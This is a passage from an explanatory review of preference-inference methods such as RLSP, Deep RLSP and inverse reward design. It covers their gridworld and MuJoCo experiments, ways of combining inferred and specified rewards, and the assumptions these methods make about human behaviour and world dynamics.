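When the vase is far away, both penalties protect it but RLSP does not. The penalties work wherever Alice walked, because breaking the vase changes a feature and can't be undone. RLSP needs evidence that she took care to avoid the vase, and there is none because it wasn't on her route.

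Shah and colleagues treat this result as a failure and a limitation of their algorithm. Lindner, Shah and colleagues reused the same world in 2021 and describe it as a test of what an algorithm *should not* learn, since a vase that survives far from anybody's path is very weak evidence of what anybody wants. By that standard, an estimate near zero is correct. Both judgements seem defensible. The inference is sound, but RLSP keeps only a single estimate, so the robot breaks something that a more cautious robot would have left alone.

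All of these results assume that the robot knows where Alice started. Usually it would not, so Shah and colleagues also ran RLSP with every state equally likely as her starting point. In this version, the robot avoids the far-away vase because Alice might have started at the purple door, and the shortest way from there to the black door goes through the vase. If she did start there, the vase survived because she went around it.

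The extra evidence is weak, but it can be enough to make the robot avoid the vase. Suppose Alice could have started in any of 20 cells. From 5 of them, she would have faced the four paths of the earlier example, three of which break the vase. From the other 15, she would never have come near it. The vase then survives with probability 0.81 if she doesn't care about it and 0.97 if she does, so its survival raises the probability that she cares from 50 to only 54 per cent. An estimate based on this would put a small negative weight on broken vases, and the robot would still go around the vase if that weight were suitably traded off against the task.

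Oddly, the robot does better when it knows less about where Alice began. The researchers explain that with a known start, RLSP "overfits" to the few pasts that fit both the start and the end, while uncertainty makes it consider a wider variety. A robot that knew where Alice began could get this benefit only by treating as possible some pasts that it knew had not happened, though a robot that doesn't know is right to consider the wider range.

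In the other worlds an unknown start changed the weights a little and mostly for the worse:

- **Room with vase.** The weight on broken vases became less negative, because many of the possible starting points gave Alice no chance to break one. The false liking for carpets disappeared, since many of the additional pasts don't cross a carpet.
- **Toy train.** The weight on a broken train became slightly more negative, possibly because some starting points were closer to the train and gave her more chances to step on it.
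- **Apple collection.** The weight on apples in the basket fell. One or two of the apples might have been there before Alice began, in which case she had picked fewer herself.
- **Batteries.** The dislike of batteries became slightly weaker, as one of them might already have been gone. RLSP also acquired a tiny preference for letting the train lose charge, because in some of the possible pasts Alice had let it stop when she could have supplied a battery earlier.

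The robot still harvested the apples and delivered the battery. The researchers concluded that a designer doesn't have to choose the starting state's probabilities very carefully, at least in worlds like these.

### How long Alice had been acting

Shah and colleagues also varied the horizon, RLSP's assumption about how long Alice had been acting, and measured how much true reward the robot earned. They kept the starting state unknown in this experiment because, with a known start and a wrong horizon, RLSP often finds no possible past. For example, Alice can't have crossed eight cells in two steps.

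The robot generally does worse if the horizon it assumes is too short. One or two steps towards a door could serve many purposes, so even a robot that knew exactly which steps Alice took would learn little about what she wanted.

If the robot assumes too long a horizon, it still learns what to avoid but may not learn what to do. An intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it if the robot believes she walked past it for 100 steps rather than 10, so the robot still avoids the vase. With the apples, a longer horizon weakens the evidence. Suppose that if Alice didn't care about apples, she would put one in the basket at one opportunity in ten. With two opportunities, she would put in two apples by chance only 1 per cent of the time, so the robot can be fairly sure she wants them there. If the robot believes she had 20 opportunities, it would expect two apples even if she didn't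 care.

With an assumed horizon of 100 steps, the state the robot finds in the battery world is possible only if Alice waited until the 98th step to put the battery in. Hardly any reward explains this behaviour, and the robot's performance dropped.

The researchers describe RLSP as reasonably robust to the horizon, because with a wrong value the robot tended to do about as well as with the specified reward alone. Chandra and colleagues call it "highly sensitive" to the horizon. Which description fits depends on what one wants from the method, since a robot with a mistaken horizon can fail to harvest the apples but still leave the vase safe. In his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah argues more generally that a final state is especially informative about what an agent should not change. These are also the preferences that people are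 most likely to forget to mention. The robustness may not carry over to real homes. Shah and colleagues point out that people make long plans with many parts, and a robot that considers only the last few steps of such a plan could infer the wrong reward.

### Simulating the past in larger worlds

RLSP's exact calculation visits every state, so it can't handle a simulated robot whose joints can take any angle and speed. Deep RLSP, from Lindner, Shah and colleagues, samples likely pasts instead. It needs several neural networks, and it trains some of them before using the observed state.

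1. The simulated robot moves about at random, which produces a collection of states and actions without any human effort.
2. One network learns from these states to describe each state by 30 features.
3. A second network, the inverse dynamics model, learns to predict the previous state from the current state and the action that led to it.
4. For the current guess at the reward, the program trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions. From the behaviour of that policy it trains an inverse policy, which predicts the action that somebody has just taken from the state in which they ended up.
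5. Starting at the observed state, the program alternates between the inverse policy and the inverse dynamics model to step back through time. It does this 200 times and adds up the features along each past.
6. It goes to the points where these pasts began, runs the ordinary policy forwards for the same number of steps, and adds up the features again.
7. It subtracts the forward totals from the backward totals, multiplies the difference by a small step size and adds the result to the weights. Then it returns to step 4.

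Suppose one feature has an average total of 8 in the backward simulations and 3 in the forward ones. With the researchers' step size of 0.01, its weight rises by 0.05, and the next policy will tend to produce more of it. The weights stop changing when the two totals agree for every feature.

The horizon starts at one step and grows to ten. The program adds a step once the difference between the simulations is small, or after ten updates at the latest. The researchers found this gradual growth crucial, because short simulations are much easier to bring into agreement than long ones. They also tried horizons of up to 30 steps and got worse results, which they attribute to errors that build up in the inverse dynamics model. If every backward step enlarged an error by 20 per cent, for instance, the error would be about 6 times its original size after 10 steps and about 237 times after 30.

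In Deep RLSP the horizon no longer represents how long ago Alice began, because the inverse models learn from all kinds of simulated behaviour and contain no information about where a person started. The horizon therefore doesn't have to be chosen as carefully, but the method can't use information about the starting state. If Alice is walking out of San Francisco airport, the inferred flight should depend on whether she started in New York or Tokyo, and Deep RLSP can't make this distinction. In principle it could even infer that the world was always in its present state and nobody did anything. The researchers didn't see this happen, and giving more weight to pasts with plausible beginnings made little difference.

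Deep RLSP was first tested in the gridworlds. In all five, the robot behaved as it had with exact RLSP, so it avoided the vase in its way and left the train unbroken. But the program received the original hand-written features, because nothing about the purple door, for example, would lead a network to single it out as important. This was the only part of the study that involved side effects.

### Running, balancing and jumping

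The main experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which researchers commonly train virtual robots to walk. Lindner, Shah and colleagues first trained an expert on the true reward and took one or more states from its performance. Deep RLSP then inferred a reward from those states. The researchers trained a new robot on the inferred reward and scored it on the true reward.

For comparison, they tried AverageFeatures, a much simpler method that ignores the past, assumes the observed state is good, and rewards the robot for being in states with similar features. If there are several observed states, it averages their features. They also tried GAIL, an established imitation method, and gave it an action and the next state along with each state they gave Deep RLSP. The table gives the scores for a single observed state, averaged over three runs.

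| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum upright | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, running forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah, running backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, if a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, if a fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

From one observed state and without any reward, Deep RLSP learned to make the simulated cheetah run backward, scoring 43 per cent as high as the expert. AverageFeatures scored 93 per cent as high. With ten observed states, Deep RLSP scored 7,917 and AverageFeatures scored 12,829, so the gap wasn't due to the choice of a single state. For running forward, the scores were too close, given how much the runs varied, to show which method was better.

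The researchers were surprised that AverageFeatures did so well, and concluded that a single state specifies running almost completely. States in MuJoCo include the speed of every joint as well as its position, as the AIhub summary also notes. A robot that copies a mid-run state therefore copies its speed too, which is most of the task of running. These scores show that the observed state was informative, but they are not evidence that simulating the past helped.

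The pendulum results are better evidence for simulating the past, but they are still weak. Deep RLSP's average of 303 has a standard error of 299, and with three runs this almost certainly means that one run reached about 900 while the other two failed. The results with 10 and 50 states have the same pattern. Deep RLSP also needed recordings of an expert in its training data. A pendulum that moves at random falls over at once, so without the recordings the networks would never have learned what a balanced one looks like.

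The low scores for the hopper are partly due to how runs were scored. Robots trained with Deep RLSP hopped but often fell, which ended the run. Those trained with GAIL stood still or toppled slowly, so they collected points for longer. When a fall cost points but didn't end the run, Deep RLSP scored higher than GAIL but still lower than AverageFeatures.

Simulating the past seems to have mattered most for skills that are hard to describe with a reward. The researchers used a program that discovers skills by itself and chose two for the cheetah, moving forward slowly while balanced on its front leg and making big leaps. From one state, Deep RLSP learned to balance on the front leg and hop slowly forward, though the cheetah sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell over. AverageFeatures produced nothing like the original. For leaping, one state led to erratic hops, and 50 states led to a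 fairly close match. A cheetah in mid-air could be doing several things, but one that is upright on a single leg with its joints almost still has probably been trying to balance.

These skills had no true reward, so the researchers judged the results by watching videos. They also trained a network to distinguish the copies from the originals, hoping to measure similarity by how hard the two were to tell apart, but this measure hardly separated good copies from bad ones.

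When the researchers trained a new robot on the inferred reward for longer, it performed worse. The balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. This is worrying for anyone who wants to use the inferred reward and not just the behaviour learned while inferring it. The reward worked under light optimisation but not heavy optimisation, which is a weakness if it is meant to keep a capable agent from causing harm.

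The simulated-robot tests all measured how well a robot imitated a skill, not whether it avoided side effects. The cheetah had no vase to break and no assigned task that might lead it to break one. It also had the same body as the expert, so it could copy the inferred behaviour directly. A household robot would have a different body and job from Alice's, so it would have to work out how her preferences apply to its own actions. On AIhub, Lindner and Shah call the method promising for learning constraints such as not breaking the vase, but they didn't test this.

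The researchers also thought their approach was unlikely to work in much bigger environments or on real robots. The inverse models were hard to train even here, and the forward simulations relied on the MuJoCo simulator itself. When they replaced it with a learned model of the dynamics, the robot did well inside the learned model but badly in MuJoCo.

### Later tests at a larger scale

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger test of RLSP or Deep RLSP on side effects. Later work has tested other ways of inferring what people want from the state of their surroundings. Chandra and colleagues found strong correlations between their model's guesses and those of 200 people, but the guesses were about what somebody was trying to do in small worlds of gems, keys and letter blocks.

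Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) ran a larger test of tidying in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*. They asked 72 people to arrange household objects in virtual fridges, pantries and other storage spaces. They then removed objects at random to make 110,000 puzzles, and tested whether a program could put the missing items where that person had put them. ConSOR, a program that uses only the objects still in place, got 37 per cent right, and 31 per cent in kinds of storage it had not trained on. The best program, ContextSortLM, got 59 per cent, but it also used other arrangements by the same person and the language model GPT-4, so the difference reflects both more evidence and a stronger model. On well-filled shelves, ConSOR did about as well as a GPT-4 program given one earlier arrangement, which suggests that a full shelf reveals a good deal about its owner's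 preferences. However, none of the programs reasons about the effort behind an arrangement, and the test does not include objects that can break.

Tests of language-model agents come closer to the original problem, since the agents have a task and must discover what its description left out. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) wrote 205 scenarios in which an agent could discover unstated constraints, including privacy boundaries and catastrophic risks, by exploring its surroundings. The best of 16 models passed 48.3 per cent of the scenarios.

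*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements. The instruction covered at most two of them, and the agent could find the others in the project's code and records or by running experiments. In the paper's running example, a user asks for a module that retries failed payments. The logs show that payments that timed out have usually gone through, so simply retrying them will charge customers twice. Eight strong models completed between 61 and 83 per cent of the tasks when all the requirements were written down, but between 3 and 28 per cent at the first attempt when they had only the partial instruction.

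The double charge is a side effect in the ordinary sense, but many of the other requirements only concern doing the job properly. The agents also read files and drew their own conclusions, rather than using a procedure like RLSP's to reconstruct what people had done. A system prompt told them to treat the instruction as evidence, which raised the share of requirements they met at the first attempt by 16 to 34 percentage points over a prompt to follow the instruction literally. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts and attributed 72 to mishandled evidence. In 21 of them, the agent ran a check that displayed the violated requirement but never changed the code in response.

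## Combining inferred preferences with the assigned task

A reward inferred from the state of a room usually favours leaving the room as it is, but people give a robot a task because they want something changed. In Shah and Krasheninnikov's example, Alice has let her room get messy, so the reward that RLSP infers won't encourage cleaning, even if she has asked the robot to clean.

RLSP assumes that Alice has already shaped the room to suit herself, so the reward it infers usually gives the current state the highest score. Shah calls this a "status quo bias". The bias helps protect the vase, which should stay as it is, but it also discourages cleaning up the mess.

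### Adding the two rewards

In their main experiments, Shah and colleagues simply added the two sets of weights:

w_final = w_Alice + λ·w_spec

Here w_Alice is what RLSP inferred, w_spec is the specified reward, and λ sets how heavily the task counts. Suppose the specified reward gives 10 points for a tidy room and subtracts 1 for each step. The robot needs six steps if it goes around the vase and four if it goes through. From the state of the room, RLSP has inferred a weight of −5 on a tidy room and −3 on a broken vase.

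| λ | Do nothing | Tidy, going around the vase | Tidy, going through the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The robot does what Alice wants only if λ is between 1.25 and 1.5. If λ is lower, the robot does nothing, and if λ is higher, it breaks the vase. If RLSP had inferred −2 for the vase instead of −3, no value of λ would work.

The designer has to tune λ by hand, and she can miss the useful range, as with the weight on an impact penalty. In the gridworlds, the researchers knew the true reward and could check the robot's behaviour against it, but nobody can do that in a real house. Shah and Krasheninnikov call the sum a "simple heuristic" and say that ideally the robot would notice where the two rewards conflict and ask Alice what to do.

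Adding rewards can also lead to behaviour that neither reward would produce alone, as Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) show in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. For example, one plan might score 10 on the first reward and 0 on the second, another 0 and 10, and a third 6 on both. A robot maximising the sum would choose the third plan, but a robot with either reward alone would not. If only the third plan breaks a vase, adding the rewards has caused the side effect.

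### Putting the task into the prior

Shah and colleagues also tried a Bayesian rule. RLSP already uses a normal prior over Alice's weights, and the Bayesian rule centres this prior on the specified reward instead of on zero. RLSP then looks for the weights w that maximise

ln p(s₀ | w) − ‖w − w_spec‖² / (2σ²)

and the robot uses them directly, with no addition afterwards. The standard deviation σ sets how far the weights may move from the specified reward to explain the observed state s₀.

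Shah and colleagues point out that centring the prior on w_spec only moves the conflict into the prior, although it looks more principled. Such a prior implies that, before the robot observes the state, Alice's own reward probably resembles the one she specified. But she probably specified w_spec to change a state that she had already arranged to suit herself, so the two rewards will differ predictably. If the prior instead gave w_spec a low probability, the robot would have no reason to do the task.

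For example, suppose Alice could have walked to the purple door or the black one, and the robot finds her at the black one. The specified reward gives the purple door a weight of 2 and the black door a weight of 0. Someone with those weights would have chosen the purple door 88 per cent of the time, so the observation is evidence against the weight that the robot needs for its task.

| σ | Final weight on the purple door, Bayesian rule | Final weight, additive rule with λ = 1 |
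|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| 3 | −0.80 | 0.44 |

With σ at 3, the Bayesian rule sends the robot to the wrong door, so the designer still has to tune a number by hand, this time σ. The additive rule works better in this example because it starts from a weight of zero, which makes Alice's choice of the black door less surprising.

To compare the two rules, Shah and colleagues varied σ in the vase, train and battery worlds and measured how much true reward the robot earned. They left out the apple world, where the specified reward is zero and the rules are identical. With ordinary planning, the robot often behaved identically under both rules, so they also tested robots that chose actions with some randomness. The rules performed very similarly, with some evidence that the additive rule was slightly more robust. The additive rule also works when the two rewards use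 different features.

### Alice's task and what should stay the same

Part of the trouble is that w_Alice mixes two kinds of preference. If Alice walked around a vase to reach the black door, RLSP infers that she likes the black door and dislikes broken vases. The robot needs the second preference, but the first belongs to an errand of hers that has nothing to do with its own. Shah and colleagues therefore propose splitting her reward into her task and her frame conditions, the things that should stay as they are. The robot would then maximise

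w_frame + λ·w_spec

and ignore her task. This would also address another of their worries, which is that a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

Alice's walk alone doesn't reveal how her weights divide into task and frame conditions, because every division predicts the same walk. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling the environment as the work of several people with different goals but the same frame conditions. Shah and Krasheninnikov add that one person whose tasks change over time might also work. If Alice heads for the black door, Bob for the fridge and Carol for the purple door, and they all go around the vase, then avoiding the vase is a shared frame condition. The method would presumably also count any goal that everybody happened to share as a frame condition.

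Other researchers have tried something similar with demonstrations, in which the robot watches people act. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) infers that if an expert passed up a more efficient way of doing a task, some unknown constraint must have ruled it out. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use the same idea and assume the robot knows the reward for each task. They explain that with only one task, a learner tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Demonstrations of several tasks help because they cover more of the environment, showing the learner that more of it is safe.

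However, a single penalty may not always capture what people share. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that there may be no penalty that explains the behaviour of two people when added to their different rewards. Suppose a household tolerates a broken vase on at most one trip in ten. Alice gains 2 points from a shortcut that breaks one, and Bob gains 5. Both do best by taking the shortcut on exactly a tenth of their trips. A penalty can explain this only if it makes the shortcut and the detour equally good, so it would have to be 2 for Alice and 5 for Bob. If the household banned breaking vases completely, any penalty above 5 would explain both people's behaviour.

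Their own method doesn't use penalties. It treats any mixture of the observed behaviours as safe, and it doesn't require knowing what each person was trying to do. Kim and colleagues object that a robot limited to such mixtures could do very badly on a new task.

### The day before the move

Suppose the robot arrives the day before Alice moves house and finds her living room full of packed boxes. Packing them took deliberate effort, so RLSP may infer that she likes having them there. If she then asked the robot to load the van, it would lose reward under the additive rule for every box it carried out.

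The mistake comes from assuming that Alice's plan ends when the robot arrives. RLSP treats the state it observes as the final result of her efforts, so it infers that she wanted the boxes for their own sake. In reality, they are a step in a plan that continues the next day. The assumption came from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, where it is more reasonable because a demonstration does end.

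A model in which Alice keeps acting after the robot arrives could explain the boxes as a means to an end. It would also need to represent the new home and that people pack before they move. Separating Alice's task from her frame conditions might also help. Most people's living rooms aren't full of boxes, so the robot could attribute the boxes to her task.

### Helping someone whose reward is unknown

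Shah's 2020 dissertation takes a different approach to the conflict. The robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows, and it treats both the state of the world and the person's later behaviour as evidence about that reward. It gets a prior from the state, then corrects it while interacting with the person.

Researchers call this kind of problem an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell described it to Filan as a game in which a person and an AI system share a goal that only the person knows, and counts inverse reward design (IRD) as an example. In formal versions, such as those in Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues' *AssistanceZero* (2025) and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the starting state and the reward come from a joint probability distribution. A robot can therefore learn about the reward from the starting state before anyone acts, and RLSP is one way to do this.

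In an assistance game, Alice's request is also evidence about her preferences, and the robot can consider why she would have made it. Suppose the robot has seen packed boxes and is 70 per cent confident that she likes boxes and 30 per cent confident that she is moving. She then asks it to carry them to a van. If someone who likes boxes would make this request 2 per cent of the time and someone who is moving would make it 60 per cent of the time, the robot becomes 93 per cent confident that she is moving. The request is not evidence about vases, so the robot remains as careful with them as before. This correction works only if the robot already considered a move possible.

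*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) models side effects using a game in which the agent doesn't know the true reward at first but will learn it after some delay. Until then, the agent has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, and the strength of that reason depends on how likely it considers each possible reward. A prior inferred from the state of the world could supply those probabilities.

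Solutions to assistance games are hard to compute. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the games are mainly an analytical tool, and that methods for tracking uncertainty about goals weren't yet good enough for very capable systems. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the few earlier experiments mostly used small grids and about ten or fewer possible rewards. Their assistant works in the building game Minecraft and learns what a person wants from the person's corrections. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that repeat many times. The assistant in that paper sees only the human's actions, not the state of the world, so it couldn't learn anything from an intact vase.

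### Using IRD first and RLSP second

The same reasoning suggests a way to combine IRD with RLSP. A company could train a robot in a mock home and use IRD to work out which true rewards are compatible with the proxy reward w̃ that it designed there. When the robot reached Alice's house, RLSP would use IRD's posterior as its prior:

P(w | w̃, s₀) ∝ P(s₀ | w) · P(w | w̃, M̃)

where M̃ is the mock home. Jeon and colleagues show that both kinds of evidence fit the same model of a noisy chooser, so a robot can use them to update a single set of beliefs.

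Each method could supply information that the other lacks. Suppose the mock home had no vases, so after IRD the robot considers weights of 0 and −3 on a broken vase equally likely. The average is −1.5, so a robot that can save 2 points by going through a vase will do so unless it plans for the worst case. In Alice's house, it finds an intact vase beside a busy path. With the four paths from the earlier example, its confidence that she cares about the vase rises to 78 per cent, and the average weight falls to about −2.3. The robot now goes around the vase even without planning for the worst case. It would still be uncertain about a vase in a corner that nobody passes.

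Using two environments has some theoretical support. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two sources of evidence narrows down the reward if each can rule out possibilities that the other can't. Most sources from a single environment leave similar possibilities open, so the paper recommends using several environments.

Existing test worlds can't show whether the combination works. Nobody had lived in the Lavaland maps used to test IRD, so their state contains no evidence of anyone's preferences. The RLSP gridworlds had an inhabitant but no separate training environment in which somebody had designed the reward. A proper test would need both an inhabitant and such a training environment. It would also have to address the formula's assumption that the company's engineers, who designed the reward, want the same things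 as Alice, who arranged the house.

### When the evidence conflicts

Multiplying probabilities in this way works well if the models behind them are roughly right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied what to do if they aren't. In their example, Alice says that she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A method that learns from her words will assign a high probability to her preferring toast, and one that learns from her actions will assign a high probability to her preferring cake. At least one is wrong, and multiplying can make matters worse. If one source puts a weight at 5 and the other at −5, each with a standard deviation of 1, the product is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The robot would be more confident than if it had used either source alone, but about a value that is very unlikely according to both.

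They argue that the robot should become less certain in such cases. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts from two reward functions and produces a range of rewards whose behaviour lies between theirs:

1. It picks a random proportion, say 30 per cent.
2. It simulates a set of paths, about 30 per cent of them from an agent that optimises the first reward and the rest from one that optimises the second.
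3. It runs inverse reinforcement learning on the whole set, as if one person had taken all the paths, and keeps the reward that this gives.

Repeating these steps with other proportions gives a sample of possible rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any reward in the sample earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two original rewards, provided the agent plans in the same slightly random way throughout. If both original rewards lead a robot to wash dishes with soap, so does every reward in the sample.

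MIRD can still miss the true reward if the two original rewards are wrong about different features. A variant, MIRD-IF, therefore also considers rewards that take some weights from one and some from the other. The researchers compared the two methods in a small cooking world, where an agent can irreversibly turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. One reward strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which kept cake and toast possible. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone in case Alice wanted pasta. Either choice could be right, depending on how the original rewards were wrong. With the additive rule, the agent immediately made cake or toast.

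RLSP supplied one of the rewards in only one of these tests. In that test, the kitchen already contained a cake, so RLSP inferred a small positive weight on cakes, and the hand-written reward also favoured cake. Under nearly every method, the agent made another cake. Because the two rewards agreed, the test did not involve the conflict between preserving a state and changing it. The agent also used a version of Turner and colleagues' penalty to keep its options open, and the researchers still had to choose its λ.

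## What both methods must assume about people and the world

Inverse reward design (IRD) and RLSP both depend on a list of features, a formula for how Alice makes mistakes, and a model of how her surroundings work. In the experiments, the researchers supplied nearly all of this. In a real home, an agent could get any of it wrong, and more evidence wouldn't necessarily correct the error.

### Features and the rewards an agent can consider

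In their main experiments, both methods could find only rewards that were weighted sums of the agent's features, so red, green and blue values would probably be too few features for IRD. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Lavaland maps, the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. A screen makes yellow by mixing red and green light, so any weights that make lava and grass both bad make the target worse than either. For example, if full red has a weight of −10 and full green has a weight of −0.2, lava is worth −10, grass −0.2 and the target −10.2.

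If the true reward isn't among those an agent can represent, the agent doesn't detect the omission. Its probabilities still have to add up to 1, so it divides them among rewards that are all wrong. Worst-case planning doesn't help much, because it considers only the rewards the agent can represent.

The Lavaland test with raw observations partly addresses this objection. With 50 numbers for each cell, the typical observation of a target is very unlikely to be the exact sum of those for lava and grass, so some set of weights can reward the target and penalize lava and grass. But richer features also allow more possible reward functions, so a cautious robot has more of them to guard against.

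IRD needs a second list, of the proxy rewards that Alice could have written. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2020 finding by Rachel Freedman and colleagues that a wrong list of options can sometimes be catastrophic for this kind of inference.

For RLSP, Shah has asked whether good features are facts about the world or already reflect human values. If they are facts, a capable AI system should find them by learning to predict what happens, since a broken vase behaves differently from a whole one. He thinks there seem to be natural ways of understanding the world, which imply certain features, but adds that these ways may seem natural only because people use them.

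The later experiments with Deep RLSP support both views. Learned features were enough to describe running, but the purple door still needed a hand-written feature. Many household objects probably do too. A robot's sensors might not be able to distinguish an heirloom from a shop-bought copy, and whether the robot should have a feature for the difference depends on the family.

Researchers still often take the features as given. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) studies what happens when a person's teaching covers some features better than others, but it assumes the robot already has a list of candidate features.

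### Mistakes that repeat

IRD also assumes that a designer's errors are independent. Suppose Alice writes proxies for five maps like the earlier one, each with a dirt route and a grass route, and all five proxies send the robot along the dirt route. Each choice is about 7.4 times as probable if she dislikes grass as if she doesn't. If her errors are independent, the five together are about 22,000 times as probable, and the agent becomes practically certain that she dislikes grass. But if she wrongly believes that the robot's wheels slip on grass, she would choose dirt on every map whatever she thought of the lawn, and the other four proxies would add almost nothing to the first.

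RLSP assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational, which likewise makes a repeated mistake very improbable. Suppose the robot finds ten unopened letters on her desk. Opening each one would be worth 1 unit to her, but she keeps putting it off. With β at 1, the probability that a Boltzmann-rational person would leave all ten unopened is about two in a million if she wanted to open them, and about 4 per cent if she preferred them unopened by the same margin. The robot therefore wrongly concludes that Alice prefers to leave the letters unopened.

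In an interview with Filan, Shah described a similar bias. Someone may prefer two chocolates in 31 days to one chocolate in 30 days, but change their mind on the thirtieth day and take the single chocolate. A Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, so when a person makes the same mistake every time, it tends to conclude that the person wanted the result. Shah still mostly accepted the model as a default because it gives every action a reasonable probability and ranks better actions higher, which he thought were the properties that mattered.

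### Separating what Alice wants from how she errs

One might hope to learn Alice's biases and her preferences together from what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate them. They call whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour a "planner", which includes all of her biases. The agent has to find both the reward R and the planner p. If Alice always walks around vases, here are two explanations:

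1. A whole vase is worth 3 and a broken one 0, and she picks the option with the highest reward.
2. A whole vase is worth −3 and a broken one 0, and she picks the option with the lowest reward.

A robot that acted on the second explanation to help her would break her vases. Watching her for longer wouldn't correct the mistake, because both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Any explanation has an equivalent alternative in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses it back before using it. This is also true of the Boltzmann formula, since exp(β·r) doesn't change if β and r both change sign. IRD and RLSP avoid the problem only because they assume β is positive.

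When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. The two explanations above differ by little more than a couple of minus signs, so this measure hardly distinguishes them. Some useless explanations may be even simpler. For example, Alice might want nothing and act out a fixed list of habits, or she might be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what she does. Each explanation requires only a description of her behaviour and a few more lines of code.

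A sensible explanation has to contain more, because separating people's values from their biases requires specifying how large each bias's effect is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that a sensible explanation needs a longer program, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the useless explanations. They do prove that the useless explanations are among the simplest, at least for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

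Whatever plan an agent follows, some reward that fits the person's behaviour would make the agent's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The remedy is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which say something about a person's values or rationality and which observation can't supply. Shah and three other researchers tested two of them in 2019 with simulated people, as he explained to Filan:

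- **The person is close to optimal.** The researchers first trained a neural network to plan perfectly, and then let it change to fit the person's behaviour. This rules out the second explanation of the vases, since someone who always picks the worst option is as far from optimal as possible.
- **The agent knows what the person wanted in some tasks.** It learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer rewards in the others. If Alice wanted to reach the black door and did so, she evidently doesn't pick the worst option.

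Both also require the planner to stay the same across similar tasks. With neither assumption, a robot that optimised the learned reward earned about zero on average. Filan thought the second assumption was less unrealistic than it sounds, because economists sometimes pay people in lottery tickets. To someone who maximises expected utility and prefers a ticket to nothing, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one.

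One could also look at how the person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident play that he holds the better hand. These exactly opposite rewards lead to the same call through different calculations. But telling the calculations apart in a human brain would require knowing what its parts represent.

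It seems reasonable to assume that people succeed more often than they fail, and this assumption is enough to choose between the two explanations of the vases. It doesn't settle the case of the unopened letters, because a generally competent person can still put off opening her post every day.

### Dust and other things that happen by themselves

RLSP needs a correct model of the world's dynamics to work out what Alice did. Suppose the robot can distinguish a dusty vase from a clean one but doesn't know that dust settles. In its model, a vase becomes dusty only if somebody puts dust on it. When the robot finds a dusty vase, it infers that Alice wants the vase dusty, so it may leave the dust there.

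If the robot knew about dust, the same vase would suggest only that she doesn't mind dust much. For example, if someone who minded would have wiped the vase that week with probability 0.8, the vase is five times as likely to be dusty if she doesn't mind as if she does.

Shah isn't too worried about this requirement. How dust behaves is an empirical fact that doesn't depend on anyone's values, and he expects powerful AI systems to understand such facts well. Still, any learned model will contain some errors. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses agents that see only part of their environment and learn from people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories. An error in the agent's beliefs about the hidden part adds a term to the error in the learned reward, separate from the usual error due to limited data. More comparisons would presumably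 reduce only the error due to limited data.

The robot also has to know what Alice believes about the world. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites evidence that people underestimate inertia and overestimate their control over chance events. If Alice thinks that a vase is fixed to its shelf, she may brush past it every day. A robot that knows the vase is loose could infer that she doesn't care whether it breaks. IRD has a version of this problem, since it assumes that she can roughly foresee how the robot will behave with each proxy. This assumption is more likely to hold if she can test the robot and watch what it does.

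### Things that nobody arranged

RLSP relies on people having adapted their surroundings to their preferences, so it can't infer that they want oxygen in the atmosphere. People didn't put the oxygen there; they evolved to breathe it. The far-away vase was a small case of the same problem, but this missing preference is more serious because everyone needs oxygen to live.

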